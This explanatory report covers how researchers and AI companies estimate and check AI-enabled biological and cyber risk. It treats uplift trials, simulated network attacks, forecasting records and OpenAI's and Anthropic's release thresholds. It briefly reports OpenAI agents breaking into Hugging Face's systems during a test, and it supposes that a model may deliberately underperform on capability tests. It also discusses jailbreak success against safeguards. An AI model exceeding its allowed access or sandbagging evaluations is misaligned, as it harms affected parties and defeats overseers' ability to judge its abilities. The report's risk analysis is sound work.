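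Forecasters seem to expect laboratory results to carry over only partly into real risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, a follow-up connected with a laboratory uplift trial, forecasters associated a future finding of fivefold uplift with a doubling of the risk. The increase is almost the same in Righetti's risk model. If science graduates become five times as likely to succeed and nothing else changes, the total risk rises by a factor of about 1.8, because most of the baseline risk comes from PhD biologists, whom the change doesn't affect.

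### Does willingness decide everything?

Another objection is that the whole estimate depends on the number of willing attackers, which nobody knows. If every group were one-tenth as willing as Righetti assumes, his estimate would fall from 1.05% to about 0.1%. He names willingness among PhD biologists as one of the two main sources of uncertainty in his baseline, along with the small chance of an extremely deadly epidemic. He argues that a simple model makes the assumption visible, and an online version lets readers enter their own value. He also thinks government agencies could narrow the range with unpublished information.

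The sevenfold increase would stay the same if the willingness estimates were all wrong by the same factor, but not if they were wrong about how the groups compare. If PhD biologists were no more willing than science graduates are at the baseline, at 0.03 per million, the baseline risk would fall to 0.05% and the estimate with AI to 0.9%, so AI would multiply the risk by 17. The multiple rises because newly capable novices make a larger relative difference when there are fewer dangerous experts to begin with. The earlier parts of the method encourage trusting the multiple more than the absolute figures, but the multiple still depends on a guess about the motives of a few people.

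Willingness also interacts with ability. In Righetti's simulations, raising the laboratory success of science graduates to 10% alone leaves expected deaths below 10,000 a year. Raising only their willingness, to 1 per million, leaves expected deaths below 33,000. Doing both raises expected deaths above 100,000. A regulator who looked at each change separately would badly underestimate their combined effect.

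### What is still missing

In their July 2026 review, Anterola and colleagues conclude that estimates for biological attacks have a different kind of problem from estimates for cyberattacks. Sophisticated biological attacks have almost never been attempted, nobody has observed their success rate, and the number of deaths is hypothetical. Experts can refine such estimates and attach ranges to them, but they have no record of attacks that they could use to show the estimates are wrong.

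They find no single estimate that covers the whole chain from idea to attack, gives a probability for each stage, starts from an explicit baseline, and has support across companies. RAND's exercise had a baseline but scored whole plans, not stages. Anthropic's uplift trials come close to covering the whole chain, but they measure only laboratory work and outsiders can't repeat them. SaferAI's published estimates go stage by stage, but they are for cyberattacks. Righetti's risk model has an explicit baseline and runs from the number of people to the number of deaths, but it treats all the laboratory work as one step, and it is one researcher's estimate, not a procedure that companies share.

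Without a common baseline, companies' results are as hard to compare as the multiples in the cyber studies. A consortium led by the research organisation FAR.AI is now estimating chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk in connection with the EU's AI Act, and SaferAI is responsible for the risk modelling.

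## How can an estimate be checked before the harm occurs?

The best check on a risk estimate is to compare it with what happens. For an epidemic or a destructive computer worm, that comparison would come too late, so researchers also need weaker checks. The table lists the main ones in rough order of strength.

| Check | What it can show | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing predictions with recorded attacks | Whether the estimated harm, or one risk factor, is about right | The rarest and worst attacks |
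| Testing part of an attack safely | How much AI helps with that part | How many attackers there are and what they want |
| Scoring experts' earlier forecasts | How well they predict related events | Whether this particular estimate is right |
| Comparing risk models and varying their inputs | Whether the result depends on one method or assumption | Errors that the risk models share |

### Comparing predictions with recorded attacks

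Some firms already check their forecasts of ordinary cyber incidents in this way, which forecasters call back-testing. Cyentia, a company that sells data on cyber risk, forecasts the chance that an organisation will have an incident in the coming year. Its *Backtesting Incident Frequency Forecasts* describes how it refits its forecasting model to data that end at an earlier date and compares the forecasts with what happened next.

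Suppose the refitted model gives each of 1,000 companies a 5% chance of an incident. About 50 should then have had one, and if the incidents were unrelated, the number would rarely fall below 36 or above 64 by chance. If 90 companies had an incident, the forecasts were probably too low.

SaferAI could back-test its baselines, which come largely from past incidents. It can't back-test its estimates of AI's effect, because there is no earlier period in which attackers had the same AI, so it would have to wait for new data. SaferAI had not compared its nine cyber models with real incidents when it published them in December 2025, though it called this an essential step. In July 2026 Anterola and colleagues, who reuse some of SaferAI's figures, still listed calibrating their own estimates against incident records as future work.

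A very large error in an estimate should show up even in poor statistics. Estimates of the worldwide damage from cybercrime span a factor of ten, so nobody can tell whether a predicted level is right. But if a survey uses the same method every year, its errors stay roughly the same, and a tenfold rise would still be visible. The survey would have to count the relevant type of attack separately, because if that type accounts for 2% of all damage, a tenfold increase in it raises the total by only 18%, which could easily go unnoticed.

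Murray and colleagues identify one prediction that outsiders could check. One of their risk models predicts that once AI can solve the hardest tasks in BountyBench, each criminal group will carry out substantially more "double extortion" attacks, in which it locks a victim's files and threatens to publish stolen copies. Murray and colleagues expect the increase to be large enough for security firms that track criminals to see it. Companies that face a huge volume of attacks, such as Google and Microsoft, might also notice changes in how often attackers succeed at a particular step. Data on these separate factors would be more useful than figures for total damage, which can't reveal errors that cancel out. For example, a risk model with twice the correct number of attackers and half the correct damage per attack would still get the total right.

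Even a clear rise would be hard to attribute to AI of a given ability, because AI models and attacks are changing at the same time. Murray and colleagues recommend recording the abilities of both the best open-weight model and the best closed model at each date, since criminals can use them in different ways. The predicted rise may also fail to appear because attackers can't get past the safeguards on the best models. The experts' estimates assumed that they could, so in that case the data would not show whether the estimates were wrong.

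### What quiet years can show

For the worst attacks, the only record may be that none has happened. If an attack has the same chance *p* of happening every year, the chance of *n* years in a row without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a 1% annual chance, 50 years would pass without an attack about 60% of the time. At 6%, this would happen about 5% of the time, which is a common cut-off for calling something too unlikely to be chance. Fifty years without an attack are therefore consistent with an annual chance of up to about 6%.

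| Years without an attack | Highest annual chance this allows |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 6% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

Righetti estimates the yearly chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker at 0.15% without the AI capability he considers and 1.05% with it. Both rates are far too low for 50 years without such an epidemic to rule out. Ruling out the higher rate would take about 280 years without one. Fifty years would pass without such an epidemic 93% of the time at the lower rate and 59% of the time at the higher one, so someone who started out thinking the two rates equally likely would end up only 61% confident in the lower one.

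Only years in which attackers had capable AI provide evidence of how much AI adds to the risk, and after two such years the limit is 78%. An AI company that cites the absence of AI-enabled epidemics so far therefore offers almost no evidence that its models are safe.

Statisticians can make a single estimate from a record with no events, but the result depends mostly on what they assumed beforehand. One traditional rule treats every annual chance from 0% to 100% as equally likely before seeing the record. After 50 years without an attack, it gives an annual chance of 1 in 52, or 1.9%, about 13 times Righetti's baseline. Someone who already thought such attacks were extremely rare would get a much lower number from the same record.

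Researchers can learn more by counting failed attempts, much as nuclear engineers counted broken pumps. Righetti's database lists 13 individuals who pursued biological agents, or about two every five years. If AI doubled that rate, the average would be four every five years, but there would be a 14% chance of seeing at least four in that time even if the rate had not changed. A tenfold rise, to about 20, would be unmistakable if the police detected and publicised the same share of attempts as before.

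### A test of laboratory skill

Some risk factors can be tested directly. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work that could be misused. The trial provides evidence on one factor in Righetti's risk model, the chance that someone without advanced training succeeds in the laboratory. Righetti is one of the trial's senior authors.

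The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 at a laboratory in Massachusetts. Its 153 participants were mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to a group that could use AI models and the internet, and 76 to a group that could use only the internet. The AI group had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological content. All participants had four hours of training in using AI before learning which group they were in.

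Participants attempted five tasks based on the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus not known to cause disease. The researchers told participants what to achieve but not how, and participants had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The people who judged the results did not know which group had produced them.

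Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three core tasks, a difference that chance could easily produce. The researchers had committed in advance to reporting this as their main result. Because so few people completed all three, the researchers later built a statistical model that also used the results of the other two tasks.

| Measure | Success with AI ÷ success without | 95% range |
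|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks, as observed | 0.79 | 0.24–2.62 |
| All three core tasks, pooled model | 1.32 | 0.69–2.35 |
| A typical task of this kind, pooled model | 1.42 | 0.74–2.62 |

All three ranges include 1, the value that would mean AI made no difference. The pooled model gives an 85.5% probability that AI helps with a typical task, but the researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

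Other results do suggest that AI helped somewhat. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, and the AI group did so about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps. For 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group than of the internet group completed the step. These results could matter for a real attack, because an attacker who gets further in eight weeks might finish if given six months.

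### How much does the trial rule out?

The trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. The actual rates were much lower, so the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that safety researchers first decide how large an effect would be dangerous, for example a fivefold increase in success, and then recruit enough people to have a 95% chance of detecting it. If the researchers find no significant effect, they should use equivalence testing to check whether the effect is demonstrably smaller than the dangerous size.

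The upper end of the trial's range is 2.62, so a fivefold increase is very unlikely for these tasks, participants and models. By a standard calculation from the published counts, any increase in success from AI was probably at most about 7 percentage points. Righetti's scenario assumes a rise of 10 points, so the AI of mid-2025 probably didn't meet his condition. This doesn't affect his estimate of what would follow if AI did meet it.

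The trial was easier than a real attack in some ways and harder in others. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, didn't have to obtain materials or combine the steps into one project, and did some tasks that were simpler than the real work. But a determined attacker could take longer than eight weeks, practise more with AI and use better tools. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst that the best models at the time could do, and those models are now more than a year old.

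The trial also tested how well benchmark scores predict practical help. The models available included OpenAI's o3, which had outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology protocols. Yet both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because watching someone handle cells teaches more than reading about it. In the DNA task, the models often suggested wrong sequences or materials, and beginners may not have known enough to notice. People who used AI more were not significantly more successful, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph for the AI to analyse.

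It is unclear how much of this was due to the models and how much to the users' inexperience. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that trials also measure what the AI can do without a person. That isn't possible for handling cells, but researchers could give an AI model the DNA-selection problem and mark its answer. If it chose correctly when an expert asked the question, the weak point would be the beginner's questions, and better training or a simpler interface might fix that quickly.

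Vaccaro and colleagues also suggest testing whether performance on a harmless substitute task predicts performance on similar safe tasks before using it to judge dangerous ones. They suggest requiring it to explain at least a quarter of the variation in performance on the safe tasks. Skill at producing a harmless virus is a plausible guide to skill at producing a dangerous one, but this trial can't show how good a guide it is.

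### Simulated attacks on a company network

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has built a simulated company network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. The test, "The Last Ones", gives an AI model a starting point in the network and measures how far it gets by itself. Anterola and colleagues collected these results:

| Model | Release | Average steps completed | Complete attacks |
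|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 1.7 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | About 11 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 6 of 10 |

GPT-4o had a tenth of the other models' computing budget, and the result for GPT-5.5 comes from OpenAI's own report on the model. Still, within two years AI went from completing almost none of the attack to sometimes completing all of it.

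With only 10 to 15 attempts per model, the success rates are very uncertain. Two successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from 3% to 56%, and six in ten with a rate from 26% to 88%. These ranges overlap, so the test doesn't establish that Mythos Preview was better than GPT-5.5. Ten failures are also compatible with a success rate of up to about 26%, so some of the earlier models might have completed an attack if the testers had given them more attempts. A larger computing budget would also have helped, since performance was still rising at the highest budget tested.

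In a risk model, these results help estimate the probability that an attack succeeds once the attacker is inside the network, but not the number of attackers, how often each attacks or how much damage a successful attack causes. They also provide little evidence about getting into the network, because the test fixes the way in. Anterola and colleagues consider the test the best public substitute for evidence on real multi-step attacks, but not a direct estimate of how often criminals would succeed.

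The results can still cast doubt on expert estimates. SaferAI's panels expected AI to help most with getting into a network, running software there and causing the final damage. In the simulation, AI models had most trouble moving between computers and getting data out. Anterola and colleagues applied SaferAI's step probabilities for ransomware to this kind of attack and got about an 8% chance of completing every step, whereas Mythos Preview completed 60% of its attempts. The two figures describe different attacks, and a simulated company may be easier to break into than a real one. But with a gap this wide, experts have a specific disagreement to examine, which an estimate of total damage wouldn't give them.

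A trial with human attackers would test more of the chain. Murray and colleagues plan to publish predictions for cyber uplift trials before anyone knows the results, and expect this to be the clearest test available to them. The trials would need to be large unless the predicted effect is large. In the invented ransomware example from earlier, AI raised the chance of completing each step from 55% to 60.5%. A trial would need about 1,700 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting that increase at one step. Testing all five steps together would still take about 1,400 people per group, even though the chance of completing the attack rises by 61% in relative terms. If AI instead raised success at one step from 55% to 85%, about 45 people per group would be enough. Small trials can therefore confirm predictions of large effects, but not of small improvements at many steps that could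 add up to the same harm.

### How good have the forecasts been?

Another check is whether the people who supply the estimates have predicted related events well. Before the results of the laboratory trial were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to forecast what share of each group would complete the three core tasks. These were the median answers:

| Forecasters | Internet only | With AI |
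|---|---|---|
| 17 virology experts | 30% | 40% |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Forecasters expected AI to more than double the success rate, but it made no detectable difference. The virologists, who knew the work best, made the least accurate forecasts, perhaps because experts forget how hard their own skills are to learn. But the groups were small, and this was only one trial.

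This record should lower confidence in expert estimates of how much AI helps beginners, including some of those in the biological risk models. But when 65 of the forecasters answered again after learning the result, their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell only from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. A small change is defensible, because the trial covered beginners using 2025 models, and an outbreak in 2028 could be caused by more skilled people or people using later models. The forecasters expect that if the trial were repeated, the success rate with AI would be 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030, so another trial could test their forecasts again.

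Forecasts about computer worms appear to have erred in the opposite direction. Halstead and Righetti asked when AI would enable a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop elite exploits. The median expert answered 2031 and the median superforecaster 2029. Both groups answered between July 2025 and January 2026, when AI models were good at finding software flaws but poor at exploiting them. After the advances of 2026, Halstead and Righetti consider both dates conservative, though they don't think AI has reached that point yet.

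Similarly, one condition in the survey of 68 forecasters on biological risk was that AI would match a top team of virologists, and o3 had done so months before the date in the question.

### What a wrong date implies

The worm survey asked respondents to forecast when AI would reach some ability and to estimate the harm that would follow. For the harm estimate, they had to assume that AI already had the ability, however likely they thought that was. If the ability arrives years before 2031, their harm estimate could still be right.

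A wrong date does undermine any forecast that combines the two. Suppose that worms would cause an average of $4 billion of damage a year without the ability and $12 billion with it, and that a government gives the ability a 10% chance of arriving by next year. It should expect

0.9 × $4 billion + 0.1 × $12 billion = $4.8 billion.

If the ability then arrives, the expected damage is $12 billion, and the government has prepared for less than half of it. Both original damage figures could be accurate.

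The error may also be a reason to doubt the conditional estimate, because the same people made it. Someone who thought AI was years away from producing exploits may have misunderstood what makes them difficult. They might then underestimate how many exploits AI could produce, which would make the damage estimate too low. Or they might underestimate how quickly defenders could use AI to find and repair the same flaws, which would make it too high. It's impossible to know which way to adjust the estimate without asking the experts for their reasons.

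If an ability arrives earlier than an expert predicted, that isn't conclusive evidence of poor judgement, because an expert whose median forecast is 2031 gives a 50% chance to earlier dates. The better test is how much probability the expert gave to the actual date. If progress surprises a whole panel of twenty experts, their errors are closer to one mistake than to twenty, because their forecasts about the same ability share most of their assumptions.

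### Agreement between risk models

If independent researchers use different methods and get similar answers, the result is less likely to depend on a quirk of one method. But both methods could still be wrong, as Murray and colleagues acknowledge. Agreement is also weaker evidence when the methods share inputs. For example, Anterola and colleagues took the basic equation and several step probabilities from SaferAI, so a match between their results would do little to confirm either. A comparison would be much more informative if one team used expert judgement and another used only insurance claims.

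### Varying the inputs

Sensitivity analysis means varying the inputs of a risk model to see how much the result changes. It can show which conclusions would still hold if some of the inputs were wrong, but it can't show that an estimate is right.

Using their illustrative inputs, Anterola and colleagues estimate that giving the public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview could add about $68 billion a year to the damage from cyberattacks. About 73% of the total comes from simple, common crimes such as fraudulent emails, and the estimate assumes that defenders gain nothing from AI. They therefore tested what would happen if AI also helped defenders against these common crimes:

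| Share of the added common crime that defenders prevent | Added damage per year |
|---|---|
| None | $68 billion |
| 25% | $56 billion |
| 50% | $43 billion |
| 75% | $31 billion |
| All | $18 billion |

The result is also proportional to the assumed baseline of $500 billion, which could plausibly be as low as $100 billion. With the lower baseline and complete success against common crime, the added damage would still be about $3.7 billion. So the estimate of about $68 billion depends heavily on both assumptions, but the claim that the added damage exceeds the $1 billion reference level does not.

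The test does not check the assumptions that stayed fixed. Anterola and colleagues chose the figures for each type of attack to add up to the $500 billion baseline, so the large share for common crime is partly an assumption. Changing one input at a time can also miss the effects of changing several together. Righetti's estimate rose much more when ability and willingness both changed than when either changed alone.

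Sensitivity analysis is also useful for deciding what to measure next. In SaferAI's ransomware model for small companies, the estimated risk depends much more on BountyBench scores than on Cybench scores, so a more accurate BountyBench result would improve the estimate more.

Murray and colleagues expect that the error from underestimating an AI model's ability will outweigh all others once analysts include it. Testers may fail to bring out the model's full ability, or the model may deliberately underperform, and every risk estimate that uses the score will then be too low. Suppose the estimated loss is $20 million at the ability that testers measured and $60 million at the next level up. If there is a 20% chance that the model is at the higher level, the expected loss is $28 million, 40% more than the estimate. An analyst who varied each step of the attack separately would miss this error,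 because the same test score affects every step.

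## How do AI companies use estimates when they decide on a release?

OpenAI and Anthropic decide whether to release a new model mainly by checking it against capability thresholds. If the model reaches a threshold, or the company can't rule out that it has, the company adds stronger safeguards and judges whether they are good enough. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires these safeguards before release for models at the High level, and also during development for models at the Critical level.

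### A threshold that needs interpretation

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union, sorts abilities into three tiers. A model reaches the second tier for biological and chemical weapons if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create a known threat. "Counterfactual" here means compared with what novices could have done with the tools available in 2021, so the baseline doesn't rise with every new model.

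The word "meaningful" is harder to define. In the 2025 laboratory trial, people with AI did somewhat better at growing human cells but no better at completing all three core tasks. Two assessors could both read the threshold correctly and still disagree about whether this counts as meaningful help.

OpenAI decides in advance which test scores would indicate that a model may have reached a new tier of capability. A low score can help rule this out. Because a high score doesn't prove it, the company also consults experts and then makes what it calls a "holistic judgment". It treats the ability its testers bring out as a lower bound on what the model can do. It has also treated models as having crossed a threshold without direct evidence, because it couldn't rule out that they had.

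This precaution makes sense because releasing a dangerous model without safeguards can cost far more than adding safeguards that turn out to be unnecessary. Suppose safeguards cost a company $50 million and would prevent an expected $2 billion of harm if the model is dangerous. They are then worth adding whenever the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 2.5%. "Cannot rule out" therefore implies a probability threshold, but the framework doesn't specify one. An assessor who worries about a 1% chance will add safeguards to many more models than one who worries only above 20%.

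### GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra is the first model that OpenAI has placed at the Critical level for cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit zero-days (flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about) of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also reaches this level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

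On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level. It had concluded this the night before, from a few days of test results and expert opinions. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all uses of the model as an agent.

These measures delayed training and added computing costs. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in part of the training of its latest models, and puts the computing cost of monitoring at roughly 20% of the cost of the work it covers. The slowdown had two causes, Astra and an incident in which OpenAI's agents, during a test, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

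On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model did meet the Critical threshold. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. These flaws were all in V8, the software that runs web-page code in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better on them than OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two zero-days. In tests led by experts, Astra broke out of a well-protected browser to run commands on the computer, and took full control of an operating system by combining several of its flaws.

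This is strong evidence of dangerous ability, but it doesn't show that Astra meets the full threshold. The examples cover one browser and one operating system, whereas the threshold requires "many" critical systems. OpenAI read the threshold cautiously rather than use this gap to argue that Astra was still below Critical, even though that argument would have spared it some burdensome restrictions.

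OpenAI then had to decide whether its safeguards were good enough. In tests with jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the refusal rate alone doesn't show how much a determined attacker could get from Astra. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI has other defences, such as programs that look for suspicious requests and closer monitoring of risky accounts.

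OpenAI concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It planned to give a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities first, then extend access to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. It also expected the safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the general release on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning.

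The threshold clearly led OpenAI to bring forward safeguards, delay development and restrict access. But once the company had classified Astra as Critical, the release depended on its judgement that the remaining risk was small enough. *Path to Astra* supports that judgement with test results but doesn't estimate the remaining harm. A 2025 critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, had already objected that the framework's sections on safeguards don't specify how sure the company must be that the safeguards work.

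### Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons

Anthropic sets two thresholds for AI help with chemical and biological weapons. The lower one, CB-1, covers help that might let individuals or small groups with few resources make known weapons. The higher one, CB-2, covers help with new weapons, which expert-backed teams might use to do far more damage than COVID-19 did. In 2026 Anthropic judged that its most capable models had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

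According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), tests showed that Claude Opus 4.6 had extensive knowledge of biology and chemistry, so the company kept it under enhanced protections called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). Separate programs check conversations as they happen, outsiders can earn rewards for finding ways around them, and staff vet users who need an exemption. Anthropic also has controls to prevent theft of the model's parameters. Claude Sonnet 4 was noticeably weaker in this area and stayed under the less extensive ASL-2 protections, which include training the model to refuse harmful requests.

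Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 could not yet help well-resourced teams make new weapons, or give novices enough help to make them, so the company relied on continued testing of the model's abilities.

The report nevertheless rates the risk from known weapons as "very low but not negligible" and the risk from new ones as "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". The risk appears to be higher for the threshold that Anthropic's models had not reached. The ratings may still be consistent with the threshold findings, because enhanced safeguards reduce the risk from known weapons, while new weapons could do much more harm and the risk from them is, in the report's words, "inherently uncertain". Someone who knew only which threshold the models had reached would probably have ranked the two risks the other way round.

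Anthropic now also tests its safeguards. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes an automated system that looks for ways around the programs meant to prevent help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic wanted the system to find at least as much as the hundreds of participants in its reward scheme could together. In October 2026 the company announced that it had met this goal ahead of schedule, after comparing the system with reward schemes for its biological weapons safeguards. The result is useful evidence about the chance that an attacker gets past the safeguards, which is one factor in a risk model, but the attackers who matter most may use methods that neither the system nor the participants tried.

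### Risk reports

Anthropic introduced risk reports in February 2026 with version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which governs how it handles catastrophic risks. It had previously published its assessments mainly in "system cards", which accompany new models and focus on their abilities. A risk report assesses the company's activities as a whole, including models that only its staff use, and Anthropic expects to publish one every three to six months. The reports cover four dangers: known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, sabotage by AI models, and the automation of research. For each, Anthropic describes how the harm could come about, what its models can do and what safeguards it has, then rates the remaining risk.

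In its ratings, Anthropic considers both marginal and absolute risk. Marginal risk is the risk its models add to the risk from other developers' models. Absolute risk is how high the risk would be if every developer had similar models and safeguards. Considering both is sensible, because Anthropic then takes the total danger into account even when each release adds little.

The February report then concludes that Anthropic's work so far passes a "societal cost-benefit test", because the risks are low and staying at the forefront of AI lets the company do beneficial things. Anthropic made this comparison itself and profits from the answer. The report gives no number for either the risks or the benefits, so a reader who disagrees can't identify which estimate would have to change to reverse the conclusion.

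Outside review may help. According to Anthropic, the trust that oversees the company has been able to request external reviews of these reports since April 2026 and must approve the reviewers. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a blog post by thezvi from autumn 2026, reports that METR questioned the methodology of a risk report but agreed that the risk was low. The reports are also more candid than some critics had expected. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi admits to initial scepticism but says the August edition revealed a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that Anthropic was not obliged to publish.

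### Do the companies publish a probability of harm?

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* comes closest to describing risk in numbers. The company reports that it estimates both the severity and the probability of harm from cyberattacks and from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Under the framework, an incident is severe if it causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. But the capability tiers are defined in words and set no limit on probability, so an outsider can't tell whether OpenAI would accept a 1% or a 10% annual chance of such an incident.

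Anthropic's February report contains a few numbers. For instance, it calls a rise of 50% or more in the likelihood of a global catastrophe a "very large increase". This shows what the company is worried about, but not how likely it thinks such a rise is. The overall ratings are all in words, which can cover an enormous range of probabilities. If a "very low" risk meant a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an epidemic that killed 2.5 million people, the expected toll would be 2,500 deaths a year. At 1 in a million, it would be 2.5.

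Verbal estimates also make it hard to see how assessors combine their evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are "very unlikely" to have severe hidden faults in their goals. It bases this on four separate arguments, each concluding only that some part of the problem is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Suppose each argument alone would cut the odds of such a fault by a factor of three. Together they would cut the odds 81-fold if they were independent, but only threefold if they all relied on the same underlying evidence. The same problem arises in estimates of misuse, when assessors combine the steps of an attack. A risk model would at least require assessors to choose a number for how much the arguments overlap.

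Neither company's published account gives a numerical probability of harm as the reason for a release. Other developers could be using such figures privately, but *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* described the typical industry approach in late 2025 as setting capability thresholds and adding safeguards when models reach them.

Both companies have changed their practices since October 2026, though mainly in other respects. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes new safety reviews at each stage of a model's development and safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A safety case can include a probability but doesn't have to. OpenAI also confirmed that it was holding back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, until it met the company's safety standards.

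Anthropic has promised a report on where it stands against its own policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). It has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and other safeguards. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no incident had prompted the delay. These precautions are substantial, but neither sets a numerical limit on risk.

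### Comparing ways to release a model

A company deciding on a release usually has more than two options. It can publish the model's parameters, keep the model on its own computers behind safeguards, or let some users have it before others. Halstead and Righetti asked the respondents in their survey on computer worms to compare three such policies, on the assumption that AI could help moderately skilled hackers write the necessary attack code:

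| Policy | What happens | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Anyone can run the model without safeguards | Used as the comparison |
| Safeguarded access | Users reach the model only through the developer, which blocks harmful requests | Skilled attackers may get round the safeguards |
| Head start for defenders | Vetted defenders get the unrestricted model four months before everyone else | Four months may not be long enough |

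The median expert and the median superforecaster both thought either precaution would reduce the risk compared with immediate open release. But respondents disagreed widely about how much, and the survey didn't produce a consensus on the best policy.

Some of the disagreement probably comes from different views about who would attack. Suppose safeguards stop 90% of the added harm from unskilled attackers but only 20% of the harm from skilled ones. Safeguards then prevent 76% of the total added harm if unskilled attackers cause 80% of it, but only 41% if unskilled attackers cause 30%. Respondents to the worm survey disagreed strongly about the abilities of mid-level attackers, which may help explain why they also disagreed about the value of safeguards.

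The value of a head start depends on how far ahead the company looks. If harm would otherwise accumulate evenly and defenders learned nothing from early access, a four-month delay would reduce harm by a third over the first year but by only a ninth over three years. For the benefit to last, defenders must find flaws and get people to install the fixes in time. Several respondents doubted that four months would be enough, and some argued that the eventual open release would undo much of the benefit. Halstead and Righetti recommend that developers designing thresholds consider the expected costs over roughly 6 to 12 months, which makes a head start look better than it would over several years.

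OpenAI's plan for Astra combined the two precautions by keeping the model behind safeguards and giving selected testers earlier access to its full cyber abilities. The survey is too small to show whether this was the best choice, but a comparison like this one could help a company choose which safeguards to add, whereas crossing a threshold only shows that it needs more. The comparison may also be more reliable than an estimate of total damage, because errors shared by the estimates being compared partly cancel out.

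### Are worded thresholds too easy to reinterpret?

Critics of thresholds defined in words worry that a company will interpret them generously, or rewrite them, when they become inconvenient. Recent events partly support this worry. *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap* reports that Anthropic found its thresholds "far more ambiguous" than expected. The company also changed its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons between risk reports, so its judgements before and after the change may not be comparable. OpenAI is revising its *Preparedness Framework*, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the company began the revision just as its models were approaching or reaching the framework's Critical levels.

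Changes to what a company must do when a model reaches a given capability level may matter even more. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that in the first version of its policy, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Version 3.0 weakened this commitment and separated what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi considers this a broken promise that many people had relied on, and describes flexibility as the new policy's basic principle.

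Not every revision weakens a policy. New evidence can show that a threshold was badly chosen, and some of Anthropic's later changes gave outsiders more power to review its work. Companies have also used their discretion to be more cautious. OpenAI rated Astra Critical when it could have argued over the wording, and Anthropic delayed its next model even though no incident had forced it to. But outsiders have to trust that the companies will make similar choices when a delay would cost them more.

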